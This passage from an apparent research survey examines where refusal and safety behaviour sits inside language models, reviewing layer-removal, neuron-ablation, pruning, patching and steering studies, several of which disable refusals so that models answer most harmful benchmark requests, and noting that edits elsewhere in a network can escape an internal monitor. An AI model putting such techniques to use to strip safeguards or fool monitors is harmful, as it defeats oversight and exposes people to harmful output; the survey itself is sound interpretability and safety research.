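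Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, place the band lower, in layers 2 to 12. They removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so that the residual stream passed through the gap unchanged. The share of AdvBench requests that received harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0% to between 91% and 93%.

That figure includes every request for which removing at least one run of layers led to a harmful answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing any particular band. A 32-layer model has 93 runs of one to three layers, which gave the experimenters many attempts at each request. If each removal had an independent 2.5% chance of producing a harmful answer, about 90% of requests would be included.

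The profile across layers is better evidence, because chance alone wouldn't make the successes cluster by depth. In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 was among the layers removed in successful runs for about 76% of requests. The figure dropped sharply between layers 3 and 5 and was close to zero beyond layer 13. The band of essential layers may be narrower than it looks, because the figures also count nonessential layers that were removed along with an essential neighbour.

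Zhao, Li and Sun also report that only 1–2% of neurons are critical to safety. They trained a classifier on each layer's activations to predict safety, then selected the neurons whose weights in the classifier had a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5. But any normal distribution has about 1.2% of its values outside those limits, so the percentage reflects the cut-off and is weak evidence of how sparse the mechanism is. Disabling all the selected neurons produced harmful answers to 47–58% of requests, depending on the model. Disabling a random set of equal size would show how much of that effect depended on which neurons were selected.

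They then repeated two interventions on limited groups of layers in Llama-2-7B. One disabled the selected neurons, and the other moved the whole vector towards the average for harmless requests.

| Layers changed | Harmful answers, neurons disabled | Harmful answers, vector moved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

Disabling neurons had the largest effect in the early layers, though only slightly larger than in the middle layers, and almost no effect in the late layers. Moving the vector worked at every depth, as expected, since all layers share the same residual stream. These experiments measured harmful answers and not general ability, so they don't show what else the changes damaged.

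Two other studies favour the early layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) traced safety to layers 2 to 6 by removing layers, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. The three *SoK* researchers also worked on that paper, so it isn't independent support. A separate group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), attributed safety to less than 1% of parameters, working together in the first several layers, in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*.

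### Why early damage can show up late

As in the toy model, late blocks can write a refusal that an earlier block caused. Ablating one block at a time can miss the late blocks if several of them do the same job. Suppose an early attention block marks a request as harmful, and four late MLP blocks respond to that mark by each adding 3 points to the score for "Sorry". The model refuses if the score exceeds 5. If one MLP block is ablated, the other three still add 9 points and the model refuses. Ablating the attention block removes the mark, so none of the four adds its points and the model doesn't refuse.

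A vocabulary readout attributes all 12 points of the refusal score to the late blocks. Ablating any one of them leaves 9 points, and the model still refuses. Ablating the early block leaves none, because the late blocks depend on its output. Ablation therefore identifies the early block, which no other block can replace, even though the score changes in the late blocks.

Early layers can also look important for reasons unrelated to safety. Every later layer builds on their output, so damage to them spreads through the rest of the network. A test of general ability therefore matters most for claims about early layers.

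### The weights behind harmful answers

The most careful checks on general ability come from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. To find which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once its refusals have failed, they estimated each weight's contribution to harmful answers, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining top-scoring weights to zero. The zeroed weights made up only 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

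The harmfulness measure was StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives high scores only to replies that are both willing and specific. With refusals disabled, pruning could cut the score by 82–95% on prompts from the same collection as those used to find the weights, while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. On a separate collection, Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had essentially no effect on harmfulness or general ability.

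The pruned models largely kept their other skills, including the ability to explain why a request was harmful. Their ability to follow instructions declined most, because they became overcautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Some of the pruned weights must therefore normally suppress refusals.

To find where the weights lie, Orgad and colleagues pruned only those within a limited range of layers and looked for the smallest range that matched the full effect. They did the same for a separate set of weights that support refusal. Layer numbers in the table start at 0. The last three columns show the harmfulness score after pruning the weights behind harmful answers, so a low score means the pruning worked.

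| Model | Refusal: smallest range found | Relative depth | Harmful answers: all layers pruned | First half only | Second half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24–29 of 48 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40–46 of 64 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Five to seven layers were enough to disable refusal, but the weights behind harmful answers were more spread out. In Llama, most of their effect came from the first half of the network, and even the best range covered 16 layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning either half alone left the model about as harmful as before, so each half could apparently compensate for the loss of the other.

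Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal works like a gate at one depth, while the machinery for harmful answers is spread across layers. Part of that contrast may come from the number of weights removed. For refusal, this search used an older method that prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. Even the share of those weights in five layers is probably hundreds of times larger than the whole set pruned for harmful answers, and removing more weights makes it more likely that pruning a narrow range of layers is enough. The search also stops after narrowing down one successful range, so other ranges might work too.

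The results are hard to reconcile with Ganguli and Moraffah's claim that harmful output comes from failures in late MLP blocks. In Llama, pruning only the second half of the network left the harmfulness score at 0.67, the same as without pruning.

### Conflicts that remain

The example with four late blocks explains why removing one late block may do nothing, but not why removing several neighbouring late layers rarely led to harmful answers in Llama-2-7B. If late MLP blocks write most of the refusal, removing those layers should have stopped many refusals. Perhaps the signal from the middle layers favours refusal words enough to produce a refusal without them. Or the model may have stopped refusing and produced gibberish, which the harmfulness score would have missed. Counting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately would distinguish these cases.

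The findings also conflict on the middle layers. Removing layers above 13, a relative depth of about 0.4, seldom mattered in Llama-2-7B, yet the layer ranges that disabled refusal in the two Qwen models begin at relative depths of 0.50 and 0.63. Both studies tested what refusal depends on, so the difference between necessary early steps and visible late ones can't explain the conflict. Model family might explain it, since the range in Llama-3.1-8B starts at layer 11, just inside the band from 2 to 12, and LOCA also restored refusals much earlier in that model than in Qwen3-8B.

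## What a depth profile can show when all layers share one residual stream

Some of the disagreement between these studies would remain even if they all used the same model and requests, because it comes from how transformers respond to interventions and generate words on any task. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from experiments on factual recall, translation and ordinary text.

### How later layers repair damage

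Removing one block's update changes the residual stream that later blocks receive. Their updates may then change to restore part of what was lost, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They compared each block's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top word with the drop in that logit when they replaced the block's update with one from another prompt.

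For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though later blocks also lost an input. In one example, replacing the attention update in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 write more strongly towards the answer. Late MLP blocks often wrote against the leading word, and did so less once the attention update that promoted it was gone. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

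Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

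Part of the repair needs no response from any later block. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the replacement contributes nothing itself, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × head's contribution

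where S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone has made up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect.

If refusals behave like factual recall, a mid-network block that writes 5 points towards refusal would appear to contribute only 1.5 when patched alone, because later layers would restore the other 3.5. An MLP block in the last layer has no later blocks to compensate for it, so patching it reveals nearly its full contribution. Single-block patches can therefore make the end of a network look more important than the middle, which may explain part of the contrast that Ganguli and Moraffah found between late MLP blocks and attention.

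A block's direct contribution can also overstate its effect. If a block writes 5 points towards refusal and this causes later MLP blocks to subtract 3.5, a vocabulary readout still gives the block's contribution as 5 points, although its net effect is 1.5.

The 70% figure comes from one model answering factual questions, and the figure for refusals could be quite different. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, patching any single attention head in a Llama model changed the outcome for at most 3 of 49 harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Steering the residual stream at layer 30, which shifts the sum of all contributions at once, cut the rate of such refusals from 55% to about 18%. Strong repair could explain this gap, but so could a signal spread over many heads, without any repair. One could distinguish the two by checking the other components' outputs after a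 patch, which would stay much the same unless later blocks were compensating.

### What late layers do on every task

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models that were processing ordinary text. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, although deleting the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, the researchers propose that transformers work in four overlapping stages:

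| Stage | What the layers do | Signs of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| 2 | Build up features of the text | Probes improve, but the next word is still unclear |
| 3 | Turn features into candidate next words | MLP neurons that promote particular words appear around the midpoint |
| 4 | Sharpen the prediction | Neurons that suppress words become most common |

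Attention updates were large relative to MLP updates in the early layers. MLP updates grew with depth and peaked near the end of the network in all 11 models measured. Neurons that promote particular words were most common about 85% of the way through the network.

So "early attention, late MLP" describes these models fairly well when they process random passages of text. A refusal has to pass through the same stages, so one would expect attention to gather the relevant information first and late MLP blocks to write the reply's opening, whether the model is refusing a request, answering a riddle or switching to French.

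The control word lists in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* don't rule this out. They show that MLP blocks in chat models promote refusal words more than arbitrary ones after harmful requests. The same blocks might promote "Bonjour" just as selectively when a user asks for a reply in French.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives some direct evidence that late layers handle the wording of refusals. It separates the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT into components for different categories of prompt. Removing the component for harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 and affected mainly those requests at layer 20. At layer 31, it affected refusals in a separate self-reference category nearly as much as refusals of harmful requests (0.65 compared with 0.75). The paper suggests that layer 31 represents the language of refusal rather than the kind of request. The estimates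 are rough, since the confidence interval for the 0.65 effect runs from 0.05 to 1.35.

### The missing control

A sweep over a harmless choice, such as the language of a reply, would show how much of the late peak is specific to refusal. An experimenter could give a chat model pairs of prompts such as "Answer in French: what is a glacier?" and "Answer in German: what is a glacier?". They could then patch each attention and MLP update at the answer boundary and compare the logits of words that open French and German replies. If late MLP blocks dominated here as much as they do for refusals, we could infer little about safety from that dominance. A peak that appeared for refusals but not for languages would be much better evidence of a refusal mechanism.

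No published version of this control seems to compare attention and MLP blocks. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, where they patched whole residual-stream vectors in Llama 2 7B. In their example, the recipient prompt was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, and the donor prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian. They replaced the last token's vector at a single layer each time and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

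| Layer patched | Answer the model favoured |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The choice of language had reached the last token by layer 12 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.38, and the word to translate arrived a few layers later. A harmless choice can therefore produce a sharp jump near the middle of a network, as refusals do. The order of the two steps depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

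This experiment weakens any argument that a mid-network jump must mark a safety decision. It can't show whether late MLP blocks play a special part in refusals, because it replaces the whole residual stream vector and so can't identify which blocks wrote the information.

### Why finding a behaviour doesn't show where to edit it

If failures in late MLP blocks cause harmful output, repairing those blocks seems the obvious remedy. Research on factual recall has tested similar reasoning. Meng and colleagues traced facts to MLP blocks in the early and middle layers of GPT models, then used the results to choose which layers to edit to change a model's answer.

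Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an edit works better at the layer where tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

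Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so the tracing results had little variation to explain. An edit can work from almost any depth without changing the place where a fact is stored, because it only has to add something to the residual stream that leads later layers to the new answer. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. On that task, the tracing results did predict success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

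Inferring a location from a successful edit is no safer than the reverse. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Adding fixed vectors to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

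Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to random heads often worked as well as edits to the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit spread across the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probes. The earlier difference between chosen and random heads came mostly from the weakness of the first editing method. Comparing results with random components, which many refusal studies don't do, is therefore necessary but can still mislead.

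Ganguli and Moraffah's defence steered the three layers with the largest patching effects. Even an improvement much larger than the 4% they measured wouldn't have confirmed that harmful output starts in those layers. And even if it does start there, another layer might be a better place to intervene.

This evidence doesn't show that late MLP blocks are a bad place for a repair, especially as the editing studies dealt with facts and truthfulness rather than refusals. An experiment could test this by applying the same kind of repair at several depths, tuning each version equally well, and comparing the rates of harmful answers, mistaken refusals and errors on ordinary tasks.

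### Decisions spread over written tokens

A depth profile describes how a network processes one token. During a long reply, each token generated from the last layer's output becomes the first layer's next input. Late layers at one token therefore run before early layers at the next, so a layer's number no longer indicates when it acts in the computation.

This matters most for reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a refusal is already determined before such models start to write. They used four models and 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each prompt, they generated five pieces of reasoning and sampled five answers from each. They scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

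For the same prompt, answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers that followed different reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation was 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed, though this model refused most requests anyway. The reasoning therefore influences the outcome, at least on prompts where a model's behaviour varies.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested when the outcome settles by restarting two models after each sentence, using the 32 prompts for which the reasoning made the most difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became predictable gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on a larger model's output, the first sentence was often enough to predict it. Two openings that restated the same request in similar words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Another model trained on the same larger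 model's output scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same openings. These prompts were selected for their variability and may not be typical, but they show that a few words near the start can matter more than anything that happens later at the answer boundary.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a model's written reasoning from that of its internal state. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and measured how often it complied when they steered its residual stream away from refusal, changed its reasoning, or did both.

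| Internal state | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original | 39% |
| Steered | None | 70% |
| Steered | Rewritten by the steered model | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten by the steered model | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the refusal, since steering worked much better without it. Reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect, about half of which remained after the steering stopped. Neither the steering nor the rewritten reasoning can explain the 94% alone. Even if steering with the original reasoning worked on 39 requests and the rewritten reasoning worked on 48 different ones, the total would be only 87. Assuming the steering was the same in both conditions, at least 7 requests needed both the steering and the rewritten reasoning.

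So in this model, the text and the residual stream jointly determine refusals. A patch at the answer boundary would test how the model turns its reasoning into a reply, but the reasoning has already settled much of the outcome by then. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports a jump in MLP writes to the residual stream at that boundary, which is compatible with this.

### What a claim about location can still offer

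Researchers can claim that, for a particular contrast between prompts and a particular set of tokens, changing the state at one depth alters the outcome while changing it at another does not. This doesn't require identifying a single location for refusal. Such a claim is useful if it could turn out to be false, and some experiments could have shown it to be false.

Lee and colleagues tried to restore refusals in a Llama-3.1-8B model that had lost them through fine-tuning, by patching in states from the original model. At layer 27, states from the original model's run on a different harmful request restored refusals at a rate of 0.90 to 0.95, close to the maximum possible in the experiment. States from a harmless prompt restored none, whereas in Kwon's experiment harmless states had worked as well as harmful ones. The layer 27 patch therefore transferred something that harmful prompts have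 in common, rather than only disrupting the compliant answer, and the model no longer needed the details of the original request to refuse.

A range of layers is often easier to defend than a single peak. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), which traces a variable unrelated to safety, repeated its patches with three different pairings of donors and recipients. The same layers had a significant effect in all three, but the comparison between layers 45 and 42 changed with the pairing, so the paper does not name a peak.

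An average over many requests can also hide several different profiles. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that safeguards in Llama 2 13B were spread over its layers, with different layers stopping different requests. A smooth averaged curve for refusal could therefore come from one gradual process or from many abrupt ones at different depths.

A monitor can usefully read a location where nothing is computed, because it only has to predict what the model will do. Latent Guard and Sentinel both predicted behaviour with some success from internal readings. Wang and Veitch are more doubtful, because a change elsewhere in the network can alter behaviour without showing up at the monitored location. This objection is serious when someone may have edited or retrained the model, but it carries less weight for an unmodified model whose developers have tested the monitor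 on the sorts of attack it will face.

### Tests that would support a claim about location

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine several controls in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with two possible answers, A and B. In one run the model was free to answer, and in the other they instructed it to withhold the answer and refuse.

Patching the last token's state from the answering run into the refusing run produced the correct answer every time at layers 22 and 26. The reverse patch produced no refusals when it covered only the last token, but at layer 16 it produced refusals in 84% of runs when it covered the last three tokens. As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong option, and patching only the last token was then enough to switch the response in both directions.

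An experiment in one direction, or on one token, would have missed this asymmetry. The control isn't perfectly matched, though. A wrong option is a single letter, while a refusal is a whole sentence, which the patched model has to complete although its prompt asks for an answer. The refusals also followed an instruction and had nothing to do with harm. The same design could be applied to harmful requests, with these additions:

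1. **Patch in both directions.** A claim about location should say whether the component proved necessary, sufficient or both. Software already makes this easy: *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score replies during training, offers both directions as standard options.

2. **Patch every token position, separately and in groups.** The positions should include the request, the template tokens and any written reasoning. The informative patches leave some positions out, since patching them all reproduces the donor's output at any layer.

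3. **Match the controls to the claim.** Useful donors include a harmless request, a different harmful request and a random vector, and the same sweep should also cover a choice unrelated to safety. More than one kind of prompt pair is needed as well. When Zhang and Nanda changed one name in a sentence given to GPT-2 small, patching missed most of the heads that write the answer. When they changed other names instead, nearly every method found all three.

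4. **Intervene on several blocks together.** To confirm a proposed set of components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing everything outside the set, on a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives. They also describe path patching, in which a patch can affect only one chosen later component. This could show whether attention causes refusals through late MLP blocks, or causes them directly while those blocks amplify the signal.

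5. **Score complete answers.** Judges should count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately. Searching for stock phrases is a poor substitute. In a check against 50 replies labelled by hand, Yang and colleagues found that such a search recognised only 36% of a reasoning model's refusals, while a safety classifier recognised 84%. A logit difference is still worth recording alongside the verdicts, to catch effects too small to tip the outcome.
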